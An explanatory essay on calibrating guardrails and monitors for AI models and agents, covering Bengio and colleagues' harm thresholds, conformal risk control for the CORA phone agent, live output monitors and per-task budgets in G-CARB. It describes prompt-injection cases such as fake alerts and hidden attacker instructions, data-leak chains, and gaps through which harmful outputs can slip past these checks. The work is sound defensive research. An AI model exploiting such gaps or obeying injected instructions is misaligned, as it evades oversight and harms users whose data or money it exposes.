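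The disadvantage is that a theory's influence now shrinks in proportion to its weight. Suppose a theory with a weight of one in a million predicts that an output will certainly cause a disaster, while all the others predict that it won't change the risk. With a low enough α, the 2025 guardrail would forecast a risk of 1 and block the output. In the 2026 guardrail, the theory adds only about one in a million to the estimate. If the background risk is 0.0001, the estimate rises by 1% and the output passes. If the background risk is one in ten million, the estimate rises elevenfold and the guardrail withholds the output. With κ = ln 2, a theory that predicts certain harm can trigger the guardrail by itself once its weight is about equal to the background risk, so the plausibility threshold is in effect lower for rarer harms.

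Some alarming theories make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.01 predicts that the harm will happen whatever the system releases. It raises the background risk from 0.0001 to about 0.01. An output that adds 0.005 to the risk then multiplies the odds of harm by only about 1.5 instead of about 50, so it passes.

The average also covers different readings of "harm". Designers name the harm in ordinary language, and the predictor is supposed to keep every reading that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose they name "serious data loss", and the posterior gives a weight of 0.3 to a reading that includes shared test data. An output with a 2% chance of destroying shared test data, and no chance of destroying anything else, then has an estimated risk of about 0.006. With a background of 0.0001, that is easily enough for the guardrail to withhold the output.

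But if a harm is described vaguely, the guardrail can miss a severe form of it. Suppose designers name "serious psychological harm". The posterior gives a weight of 0.3 to a broad reading that already applies to 20% of users, and 0.7 to a narrow one that applies to 1 in 10,000. The average background risk is then about 0.06, so the limit is about 0.113. An output that raised the probability of the narrow harm from 0.0001 to 0.05 would bring the average to about 0.107, which is below the limit, so it would pass. Designers could avoid this by giving each severe harm its own trigger. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harm to people. They add that a description good enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend.

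### A margin for the predictor's errors

Because the predictor only approximates the posterior, Bengio and colleagues call for a margin of error. Suppose its estimates are almost always within 0.005 of the posterior's values. A developer who wants to keep the posterior's probability of harm below 0.02 should then require an estimate below 0.015. A more accurate predictor would need a smaller margin, but the paper doesn't calculate a margin.

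The trigger depends on two estimates. If each could be off by 0.1 in log-odds, the increase could be off by 0.2, so a developer who wants a real limit of κ = 0.69 should withhold outputs at 0.49. If each could be off by 0.35, a factor of about 1.4 in the odds, the margin would use up all of κ and the guardrail would have to withhold everything.

Rare harms require very accurate estimates. Suppose the predictor puts the risk at 0.0002 without an output and 0.0003 with it, an increase of 0.41 in log-odds. If each estimate is off by 0.0001, the posterior's values could be 0.0001 and 0.0004, so the output would quadruple the odds.

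Even a well-chosen margin would not cover every query. Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor may be confidently wrong on a few. They suggest that future work estimate the predictor's error directly and adjust κ to match.

### Many outputs, one allowance

A second number, A_safe, caps the increase in log-odds over the whole deployment. The comparison here is with a system that never releases anything.

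Bengio and colleagues point out that outputs that each stay under κ can together exceed A_safe. If ten outputs in a row each nearly doubled the odds, a risk of 0.0001 would grow to about 0.09. Each output could pass because the earlier ones had raised the background risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar "boiling frog" effect across the AI industry, in which total risk climbs undetected because the baseline keeps moving.

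The increases don't always add up so simply. The trigger compares releasing an output with withholding it while the rest of the deployment stays the same. Suppose either of two answers would be enough for a user to build a weapon. If the predictor gives a high probability that the system will release the second answer anyway, withholding the first barely lowers the predicted risk, so the first passes, and the second can pass for the same reason.

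A developer therefore has to check, or assume, that the guarded system would stay within A_safe even with a perfect predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the allowance among the outputs, either with a fixed limit for each or with a running budget, but don't work out a method. Equal shares become tiny as the number of outputs grows. Suppose the increases add up and A_safe is ln 2. With 25 outputs, each could raise the odds by less than 3%. With a million, each could raise the log-odds by only 0.0000007, far smaller than any realistic margin for error.

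A running budget would waste less, since most outputs barely affect the harm and would use almost none of it. But over a million outputs, small errors in the estimates could add up to more than the whole allowance. The paper also mentions resetting the budget for each episode, but then the total allowance would grow with the number of conversations.

The US nuclear regulator has dealt with a similar problem by limiting total risk as well as increases in risk. NRC (1997) describes draft guidance that required proposed increases and their cumulative effect to be small and to keep risk within the regulator's safety goals. The guidance included a baseline of 1 in 10,000 per year for the frequency of reactor core damage.

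### When withholding is not safe

Both κ and A_safe are based on the assumption that releasing nothing is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues warn that abstaining sometimes carries its own risk, and that the threshold then needs separate analysis.

The guardrail is more permissive when the baseline is more dangerous. Suppose a user in crisis has a 0.20 risk of serious harm if a chatbot stays silent, 0.30 if it gives a poor reply, and 0.05 if it connects the user to a counsellor. Compared with silence, the poor reply raises the log-odds of harm by 0.54, which is below the threshold κ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the guardrail allows it. Compared with connecting the user to a counsellor, the increase is 2.1, so the guardrail would withhold the reply.

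For agents, the paper recommends a conservative default action instead of simple abstention. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent proposing a software patch that might interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Without the patch, however, the existing weakness remains. They would let the system run further checks, ask for human approval or switch to a safer fallback. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the general point that even a guardrail that stops every unsafe output can create risk through what it excludes.

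The baseline also depends on what other companies do. If another company's model would answer the toxin question, withholding the answer prevents less harm, so the estimated increase is smaller. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. Scientist AI's baseline is the second kind, because it removes only the system's own output from the current world. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also count the systems they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

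### What the safety theorem bounds

In the paper, a predictor is dangerous if the guarded system built on it would exceed A_safe. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were 1 in a million and the factor 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000.

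In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues expect the product to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its predictions. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error would refute this expectation, though a failed search would not prove it.

A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot illustrates the argument. To severely harm many initially healthy users, the chatbot would probably have to influence them gradually, and the guardrail would have to misjudge many replies as safe. If the harm took 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, only 1 predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes them all.

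The tiny figure depends entirely on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. A predictor that rated flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the share of such predictors could be close to 1%. The example also gives no method for dividing A_safe among the 10,000 replies. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the safety argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

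Bengio and colleagues treat A_safe as a normative choice for the designer and do not calculate a value for it. A lower value permits less risk, but it also makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can weaken the theorem's bound.

A designer with an explicit budget could still derive a value for A_safe. Suppose the whole deployment may add at most ε = 0.001 to a background risk of 0.0001, and the theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to 0.0001. Even if a dangerous predictor made the harm certain, that possibility would use at most 0.0001 of the budget. The remaining 0.0009 allows the risk to rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, which gives an A_safe of about 2.3. The designer would then have to confirm that the theorem's bound holds at that value, and would still rely on the posterior's estimates of harm.

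## A phone-operating agent: choosing the cut-off on held-out data

Both guardrails from Bengio and colleagues need accurate probabilities of harm, which are hard to check when the harm is rare. A developer can instead collect actions that an agent has proposed, label each one as harmful or harmless, and choose the cut-off on a risk score that would have let through an acceptably small number of the harmful ones. *Conformal risk control* is a way of choosing the cut-off that gives a guarantee about the next action, however good or bad the score is.

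Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use it for agents that operate a phone. Such an agent takes in a screenshot and proposes one tap, swipe or text entry at a time. A wrong tap can send money to the wrong person, grant an app access to private data or make an irreversible purchase. CORA leaves the agent unchanged and adds a second model, the Guardian, which receives the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and returns a score from 0 to 1. If the score is at or below the cut-off, λ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a third model, the Diagnostician, explains the danger and decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider.

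### From a budget to a cut-off

The held-out actions form the calibration set. An action counts as harmful if it would violate the user's goal or bring an unsafe outcome closer, such as leaking a private message. With n actions in the set and a risk budget of ε, the developer chooses the largest λ for which

(harmful actions let through + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 stands for the agent's next action. Nobody knows its label yet, so the rule counts it as harmful and let through.

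Suppose the budget is 10% and four of the 29 labelled actions are harmful, with scores of 0.35, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.90. Letting two harmful actions through gives 3 ÷ 30, which is exactly 10%. Letting three through gives 4 ÷ 30, which exceeds the budget, so λ has to stay just below 0.71. The scores of the 25 harmless actions don't affect this choice, but the guardrail will also block any that score 0.71 or more.

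The score doesn't have to be a probability, because only the order of the scores matters. Squaring every score would change λ but allow the same actions. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies the same rule to a model that solves mathematical problems and can withhold an answer. The score in that paper is the average surprise of the least expected tenth of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), which often exceeds 1.

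CORA's scores would be misleading if read as probabilities of harm. Half of the Guardian's training examples were harmful, although harmful actions are rare in practice, and training gave each harmful example three times the normal weight. With a budget of 5%, the rule set the cut-off at 0.952, so an action with a score of 0.95 goes ahead. Even so, only 2.42% of the proposed actions in the held-out data were both harmful and executed. When Feng and colleagues removed the part of the system that keeps on-screen text from overriding the user's goal, the same budget gave a cut-off of 0.378. Less accurate scores don't break the guarantee, but they usually mean blocking more harmless actions.

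### Why the guarantee holds

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof, which needs two conditions. The calibration actions and the next action must be *exchangeable*, meaning their joint probability is the same in any order, as with cards from a shuffled deck. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. The loss must also be *monotone*, which here means lowering the cut-off never lets more harm through.

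Someone who already knew the scores and labels of all n + 1 actions, including the next one, could pick the largest cut-off, λ′, at which the harmful actions let through make up at most a share ε of the n + 1. This cut-off depends only on which actions are in the collection, not on their order. Because the actions are exchangeable, the next action is equally likely to be any member of the collection, so the probability that it is harmful and let through at λ′ is at most ε.

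The developer doesn't know the next action's label and assumes the worst. Any cut-off that passes the developer's test also passes the informed person's, so λ is never above λ′. Since a lower cut-off never lets more harm through, the probability at λ is at most ε too.

The argument has to use λ′ because the developer's own cut-off depends on the n calibration actions but not on the next one, so it doesn't treat all n + 1 actions alike. The proof in CORA's appendix omits this step, though its conclusion is correct.

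The theorem also covers graded harm, as long as the loss has a maximum. Suppose the worst harm counts as 1 and deleting rows from a production database counts as 0.7, in line with Anthropic's severity scale. A budget of 0.01 and 999 labelled actions would then allow twelve of these deletions (a total loss of 8.4) but not thirteen (9.1). The budget now limits the average severity per proposal instead of the probability of harm.

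Monotonicity fails if blocking can do harm, for instance by stopping a transfer between two accounts halfway. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget. They fix this by replacing the loss at each cut-off with the worst loss at that cut-off or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it's only useful if the original loss was nearly monotone.

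Exchangeability is harder to arrange for an agent, because successive taps in one task resemble each other much more than taps in different tasks do. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task on the same side of the split between training, calibration and test data. This stops near-copies from appearing in more than one set, but it doesn't make the steps exchangeable. Chen and Li avoid the difficulty by treating each mathematical problem and its whole answer as one case. For a phone agent, the equivalent would be to count harm per task. The guardrail also changes the agent's later steps, since a blocked agent goes on to screens it would not otherwise have reached. The theorem doesn't cover such changes in conditions.

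### How many labelled actions a budget needs

With a budget of 1% and 999 labelled actions, a cut-off can let through up to nine harmful ones, because (9 + 1) ÷ 1,000 is exactly 1%. With 99 actions, it can't let any through, because (0 + 1) ÷ 100 is already 1%. With 98, even a cut-off that lets no harmful actions through gives 1 ÷ 99, which is just over 1%, so no cut-off meets the budget and the guardrail has to block everything.

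The smallest budget that n labelled actions can support is 1 ÷ (n + 1). CORA's analyses used 1,075 held-out actions, which could support a budget of about 0.09% at best. A budget of one in a million needs 999,999 labelled actions, and none of them can be both harmful and let through.

The developer can't reach that number by adding extra harmful examples to the calibration set, because the set would no longer resemble the agent's real proposals. So if harm is rare, nearly all the labelling effort goes into harmless actions.

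The labels also have to be right, because the guarantee is about harm as labelled. If labellers miss a third of the harmful actions at random, a labelled rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of 1.5%. CORA uses a language model as the judge for its benchmark, and Feng and colleagues report that it agreed well with human annotators. However, for two of the three types of harm, the judge is instructed to answer "harmless" when the evidence is insufficient, so any errors are probably more often undercounts of harm than overcounts.

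### A share of all proposals

Feng and colleagues write that a 1% budget ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". But the theorem limits harmful actions that are executed as a share of everything the agent proposes, including what the guardrail blocks, so the harmful share of executed actions could still average more than 1%.

If the guardrail blocks few proposals, the share of executed actions that are harmful is close to the share of proposals that lead to harm. Out of 1,000 proposals, a 1% budget allows ten harmful actions on average. If 900 proposals go ahead, those ten are 1.1% of the executed actions. If only 100 go ahead, up to 10% of the executed actions may be harmful, and the guarantee still holds.

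A system can stay within its risk budget even when a much larger share of the answers it submits are wrong. Chen and Li set a budget of 6.5% for wrong answers on a set of hard problems. Their system submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of the problems and right answers to 16.6%, so about 26% of its submitted answers were wrong. Chen and Li state that their bound is not an error rate among submitted answers.

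*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes between limiting harm as a share of all proposals and limiting it as a share of executed actions. The first target suits a fixed risk budget, since the expected total harm over m proposals is then at most ε × m, while the second suits a user who wants to trust the actions that are executed. The standard rule can't guarantee the second target because the harmful share of executed actions isn't monotone in the cut-off. For example, one cut-off might let through 100 actions, two of them harmful, and a lower one might let through ten, one of them harmful. The lower cut-off halves the number of harmful actions but raises their share from 2% to 10%. Bai and Jin give a different method for this target, which decides on a batch of cases together and still relies on exchangeability.

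Even a guardrail with an ideal score has to block some actions. If 5% of proposals are harmful and at most 1% of executed actions may be, it must block at least (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.01), or about 4.04%, of proposals. Blocking only 4% would leave harmful actions equal to 1% of proposals but 1.04% of executed actions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that this minimum applies to any method that makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed. Real guardrails block more than the minimum because their scores rank some harmless actions above harmful ones.

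An agent can also meet a budget set as a share of all proposals while its harm is concentrated in one kind of action. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the example of a method that is right 90% of the time because it is always right for a group that makes up 90% of the population and always wrong for everyone else. If payments are 1% of a phone agent's proposals, the agent could send every payment to the wrong person and still meet a 1% budget, provided that nothing else went wrong. A developer can prevent this by choosing a separate cut-off for payments, but a 1% budget for payments alone needs at least 99 labelled payments, which would take about 9,900 proposals from ordinary use to collect.

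### CORA's results

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. A third of the harmful tasks are requests from a malicious user, a third contain hostile text such as a fake alert, and a third have an innocent goal that the agent could pursue in a harmful way. The main comparisons use AutoGLM, an open phone agent, with and without various safeguards. On the harmful tasks, the results were:

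| Agent | Harmful and executed, share of all steps | Executed, share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.50% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.44% |
| AutoGLM with a safety prompt | 4.30% | 45.45% |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% |
| AutoGLM with a keyword filter | 24.37% | 47.47% |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% |

The overall harm rate was slightly higher with CORA than with AutoGLM alone, but many more steps went ahead. Of the steps executed, the paper reports that 5.34% were harmful with CORA and 6.42% with AutoGLM alone. The paper calls the last column the "Goal Achievement Rate", but its appendix defines this as the share of steps executed, so 79.80% is not the share of tasks completed.

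These comparisons are hard to interpret. A filter that only blocks can't increase harm on a fixed set of proposals, yet the keyword filter appears to have raised AutoGLM's harm rate almost sevenfold, so the methods were probably tested on different proposals. Some of the figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. Dividing AutoGLM's 3.58% by its 44.44% gives a harmful share of about 8.1%, but the paper reports 6.42%.

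The results also do not test the theorem, because people wrote the Phone-Harm tasks separately from the calibration data. The 1,075 proposed actions in the held-out data are a better test. Of these, 967 went ahead at the cut-off of 0.952, and 26 of those were harmful. That is 2.42% of all the proposed actions, about half the 5% budget.

A second analysis used the same cut-off but compared the Diagnostician with a simpler set of rules. With the Diagnostician, 93.30% of actions were executed and 5.67% were both harmful and executed, which is over the budget. If these were the same 1,075 actions, about 36 more were executed than in the first analysis, and about 35 more were both harmful and executed. The paper doesn't explain the difference. But the share executed at a given cut-off changed when the rules replaced the Diagnostician, which suggests that the step handling rejected actions releases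 some of them. The guarantee covers only the actions that the cut-off lets through, so the calibration needs to include any later step that can overrule a rejection.

Feng and colleagues found that the Diagnostician rarely intervened on harmless tasks, doing so in 0.42% of steps, compared with 19.23% on harmful tasks. In 20 ordinary tasks from AndroidWorld, a test of general ability, AutoGLM completed six alone and eight with CORA, perhaps because the Diagnostician helped it correct wrong taps, though a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. GPT-5 mini completed 11, and the paper describes CORA as retaining 72.7% of that performance, but a comparison with a different agent doesn't measure how the guardrail affects AutoGLM's performance.

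CORA's false-alarm rate was much higher on MobileRisk, a separate safety benchmark. It caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. AutoGLM alone caught 44% of the risky cases and flagged 26% of the safe ones. A user whose phone agent stopped at about half of its harmless actions would probably turn the guardrail off.

### On average, or with 95% confidence

The theorem's guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. But the developer draws only one set and may use the resulting cut-off for millions of actions. If that set happens to contain too few low-scoring harmful actions, the cut-off will be too high for as long as it is used.

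If the cases are independent, the scores have no ties and harmful actions are common enough for the budget to matter, the true harm rate varies between calibration sets according to a known distribution, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* describes. For 999 cases and a budget of 1%, the rate averages 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.31%. It exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and 1.5% for about 7%. The spread shrinks with the square root of the sample size, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), so 99,999 cases would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.03%. The rate would still exceed the budget nearly half the time, but usually by very little.

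In one of their main tests, Chen and Li's system submitted wrong answers to 7.1% of 500 problems, exceeding its budget of 6.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since either the calibration set or the test problems could have been slightly unrepresentative by chance.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true harm rate at the chosen cut-off is within the budget. For each possible cut-off, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the harm rate, which the true rate exceeds with probability at most δ. The developer then picks the highest cut-off where the bound is below ε at that cut-off and every lower one.

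Trying many cut-offs does not raise the chance of choosing one with a true harm rate above ε beyond δ, because the harm rate is monotonic in the cut-off. To reach such a cut-off, the developer must first pass the one at which the true harm rate is exactly ε. The developer can pass it only if the bound there is below ε, and so below the true rate, which happens with probability at most δ.

For yes/no harm, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no action that was both harmful and let through among 299 independent cases would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. So 299 cases without such an action certify a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 298 fall just short. The same calculation gives the last column of this table, in which no labelled case may be both harmful and let through:

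| Risk budget per proposal | Fewest cases for the average guarantee | Fewest cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

The stronger guarantee requires a minimum of about three times as many cases, and it is still stricter when there are more cases than that. With 999 cases and a 1% budget, a developer could let through at most four harmful actions under the stronger guarantee, compared with nine under the weaker one. With CORA's 1,075 actions, the lowest rate anyone could certify at 95% confidence is about 0.28%.

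The 95% version seems better for a company that calibrates a guardrail once and then runs it on many phones, because an unlucky calibration sample would affect every user. The average version makes more sense for a developer who recalibrates often on fresh data, since risks above and below the target would tend to average out over time.

### The two guarantees in a live monitor

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two kinds of calibration on monitors that check a language model's output as it appears. After each step, a separate model estimates how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a cut-off. They tested the monitors on step-by-step mathematics, where "unsafe" meant a wrong final answer, and on two collections of harmful text.

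In most of Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, the risk budget limits false alarms, so the stricter calibration makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm. On the mathematical problems, the average version caught more wrong answers than the stricter 95%-style version, and slightly earlier. Both typically raised the alarm about halfway through the answer and kept false alarms within their respective guarantees. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stricter version when a single violation would be serious and there is enough calibration data.

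When the budget is on missed harm, stricter calibration produces more alarms rather than fewer. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on the mathematical problems, and both versions kept missed errors at the chosen level. But when that level was low, the monitor raised many false alarms. This was worse for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a weaker model that solved 26%.

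The quality of the score mattered a lot. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one collection of harmful text, where it used a model trained to spot harm word by word. It caught fewer than 80% in the other, where it used a general-purpose safety classifier. In the mathematical test, with a false-alarm budget of about 30%, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of the weaker model's wrong answers, compared with only about half when using the weaker model's own confidence.

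Their definition of missed harm, the share of harmful outputs that the monitor misses, suggests a way to handle rare events with fewer labels: the developer calibrates on harmful examples alone. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is harmful and the guardrail misses at most 1% of harmful proposals. Then at most one proposal in a million is both harmful and executed. For the average guarantee, 99 harmful examples are enough, compared with 999,999 labelled proposals under the direct method.

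Those 99 harmful examples are hard to find. If one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, finding them would take about 990,000 ordinary proposals. A developer could write harmful examples instead, as Feng and colleagues did for their benchmark, but the guarantee would apply only if real harmful proposals resembled the written ones. The developer would also need a reliable upper limit on how often the agent proposes something harmful, which again takes many ordinary proposals if the rate is low.

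### Spending the unused part of the budget

The standard rule can leave part of its budget unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, October 2026) gives a way to recover some of it. For each possible next case, the method adds that case to the calibration set and treats each member of the enlarged set in turn as the unseen one. If the total loss across these turns is below the budget, the method shares out the difference and loosens the cut-off accordingly. The method is never more cautious than the standard rule, needs no extra data and keeps the average guarantee.

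A test of the new method used an image classifier that names a broader category when it is less sure. With 50 calibration images and a risk limit of 15%, the standard rule had an average risk of 14.21%. After 500 rounds of the new method, the average risk was 14.95%, and the average prediction covered 8.92 possible labels instead of 10.77, about 17% fewer.

A guardrail like CORA's would gain nothing from this if harm is simply yes or no and a harmful action can receive any score. With 999 labelled actions and a 1% budget, the enlarged set has 1,000 members and the budget allows ten harmful actions. If the set contains at least ten harmful actions and no tied scores, exactly ten harmful actions get through when each member is treated in turn as the unseen one, so the standard rule already uses the whole budget. Other sample sizes may leave some of the budget unused, but always less than one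 action, and any increase in the cut-off could let a whole harmful action through. A guardrail that grades harm by severity could have more to gain, because the standard rule assumes that the next action will do the worst possible harm.

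## Tool-using agents: counting harm per task

CORA limits harm per proposed action, which assumes that someone can identify the harmful action. Suppose an office agent reads a private certificate, copies it into a note and emails the note to an outsider. Each action is routine, and the leak comes from doing them in that order with the same data. *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes the general pattern, in which an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out are each useful alone but together let an attacker steal the data.

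*G-CARB* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to whole tasks. Its basic method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), records the harm an agent has done so far in a task and sets the cut-off so that, on average, the share of tasks with any recorded harm stays within the budget. G-CARB adds a rule for choosing which earlier steps count when the safeguard scores the next one.

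### Replaying logged tasks

The developer starts with logs of tasks that the agent carried out without a safeguard. For each log and each possible cut-off, λ, a program scores the proposed steps in order and stops at the first one that scores above λ, where the safeguard would have ended the task and handed it to a person. The program then records whether any harm had occurred by that point.

Suppose the three steps of the certificate task score 0.14, 0.15 and 0.99. At λ = 0.5, the replay stops before the email and the task counts as harmless. At λ = 0.99, the email goes ahead and the task counts as harmful. At λ = 0.1, the replay stops before the agent has read the certificate, so the agent does no harm but gets no work done. If the agent had sent money to a fraudster before these steps, the task would still count as harmful even if the email were blocked.

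Replaying every log gives the number of harmful tasks at each cut-off. The developer picks the largest cut-off λ that satisfies the same formula as in CORA, with tasks in place of actions. The loss is monotone because a higher cut-off never makes the replay stop earlier and recorded harm is never erased. The tasks must be exchangeable, but the steps within a task can depend on each other in any way, so it is no longer a problem that successive steps resemble each other.

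A replay is accurate only if the safeguard does not affect the agent before the first block and the task ends at that block. It would be inaccurate for Claude Code's guardrail, which notifies the agent of a block and lets it try another approach.

### One leak in twenty steps

One leak in a 20-step task means the whole task has failed, but the harm rate is only 5% per step. Suppose 30% of an agent's 20-step tasks end with a leak at the last step. The average harm rate is then 1.5% per step, so a developer with a budget of 5% per step could switch the safeguard off and stay within budget. Even if every task ended this way, the rate would only reach 5%.

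Extra harmless steps also lower the rate of harm per step. One leak in a ten-step task gives a rate of 10%, and ten more harmless steps would halve that rate without undoing the leak.

Tasks of this length are common. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports that the longest run of actions without human input in a staff member's Claude Code session averaged 21.2 in August 2025, up from 9.8 six months earlier.

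A developer could convert a task budget into a step budget by dividing it by the number of steps in the longest task. If tasks have at most 20 steps, at least 5% of the steps in any harmful task are harmful, so an average step rate of 0.25% means that at most 5% of tasks are harmful. But calibrating to a step budget of 0.25% requires at least 399 labelled tasks, compared with 19 for calibrating directly to a task budget of 5%. The step budget is also too strict for shorter tasks, since one leak in a five-step task gives a step rate of 20%.

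Wrongly blocked steps also add up over a task. The Claude Code guardrail blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If its errors were independent, about 8% of harmless 21-action tasks would be wrongly blocked at least once. CARB would end each of those tasks. Anthropic notes that ending a session at every false alarm would be a serious problem for long tasks. Claude Code instead lets the agent continue until it has been blocked three times in a row or 20 times in total.

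Anthropic has also measured harm per session. It checked sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026 for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved each command and 2.4% of those where the guardrail did. The study covered only flagged sessions, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

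A safeguard can look effective when measured per action even if few tasks end well. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, with a checker that reviewed every proposed action. The checker intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The 94% figure is ambiguous because the paper's abstract gives it as a share of actions and its introduction gives it as a share of tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the result as a gap between action-level and task-level safety, and notes that nobody has independently replicated the result.

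### Scoring a step by what led to it

Counting harm per task doesn't help the safeguard detect a leak. A safeguard that scores only the proposed email can give the certificate note and a harmless note the same score. Yu and colleagues prove that identical scores force a safeguard to stop harmless work. Suppose half of an agent's tasks would end in a leak if not stopped, and the other half are harmless but have the same scores all the way to the last step. If the budget allows leaks in 10% of all tasks, at most 20% of the harmless tasks can reach that step, because the safeguard has to treat both kinds alike.

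The safeguard therefore needs to consider earlier steps. G-CARB links two steps if, for example, they share a file or account identifier, or if distinctive text from one reappears in the other. When the agent proposes to send something out, G-CARB looks for a chain of links from a private source to that step. It scores the proposal together with the connected steps and leaves out the rest of the history. The harm record still covers everything the agent has done.

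The score is a fixed sum of weights that Yu and colleagues chose before calibration. The table applies these weights to two emails, assuming that each counts only as an external action. The agent has read the certificate in both cases, but the second email contains an unrelated public note.

| Part of the score | Certificate note | Public note, whole history scored | Public note, connected steps only |
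|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| External action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Risky type of action | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Earlier private read | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Private data reach the email | 0.52 | – | – |
| Earlier private read, not connected | – | 0.16 | – |
| Total | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, a safeguard that scored the whole history would block the harmless email, while G-CARB would allow it. Both would block the leak. Scoring needs no further calls to a language model, although Yu and colleagues did not measure how long it takes to build the links.

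### The AgentDojo experiment

Yu and colleagues tested the methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools on data an attacker may have tampered with. *StepGuard* (2026) lists email management, banking and travel booking among the benchmark's tasks. The original version, from *AgentDojo* (2024), had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases.

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters, each carried out 984 logged tasks without a safeguard. The harm record covered leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, messages and security events. Apart from leaks, it mainly counted cases where the agent carried out an attacker's hidden instruction. Qwen2.5 caused at least one harm in 130 tasks, and Qwen3 in 221. Yu and colleagues then split each model's logs at random into 492 calibration tasks and 492 test tasks. They did this 200 times and averaged the results.

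For comparison, a safeguard was calibrated on the harm rate per step, with budgets of 5% and 10%. With Qwen2.5, harm occurred in 13.3% of test tasks under both budgets, the same as with no safeguard. With Qwen3, harm occurred in 22.5% of tasks under the 10% budget, also the same as with no safeguard, and in 15.4% under the 5% budget. The harm rates per step were between 2.7% and 4.4%, so the safeguard met its per-step budget in all four cases.

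This safeguard also scored only the proposed step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting harm per task instead of per step. But a better score would not have helped Qwen2.5, because its harm rate per step was only 2.7% with every step allowed. Its tasks were also short. Harm rates of 13.3% per task and 2.7% per step imply about five steps per harmful task. With 20 steps, the rate per step would have been below 1%.

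Calibrating on whole tasks kept average harm within the budget. Yu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the earlier steps to score. One was a control that picked them at random, taking as many as G-CARB would have at the same point:

| Model | Budget per task | Tasks with harm | Tasks stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
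| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 15.9% | 32.0% | 19.6% |

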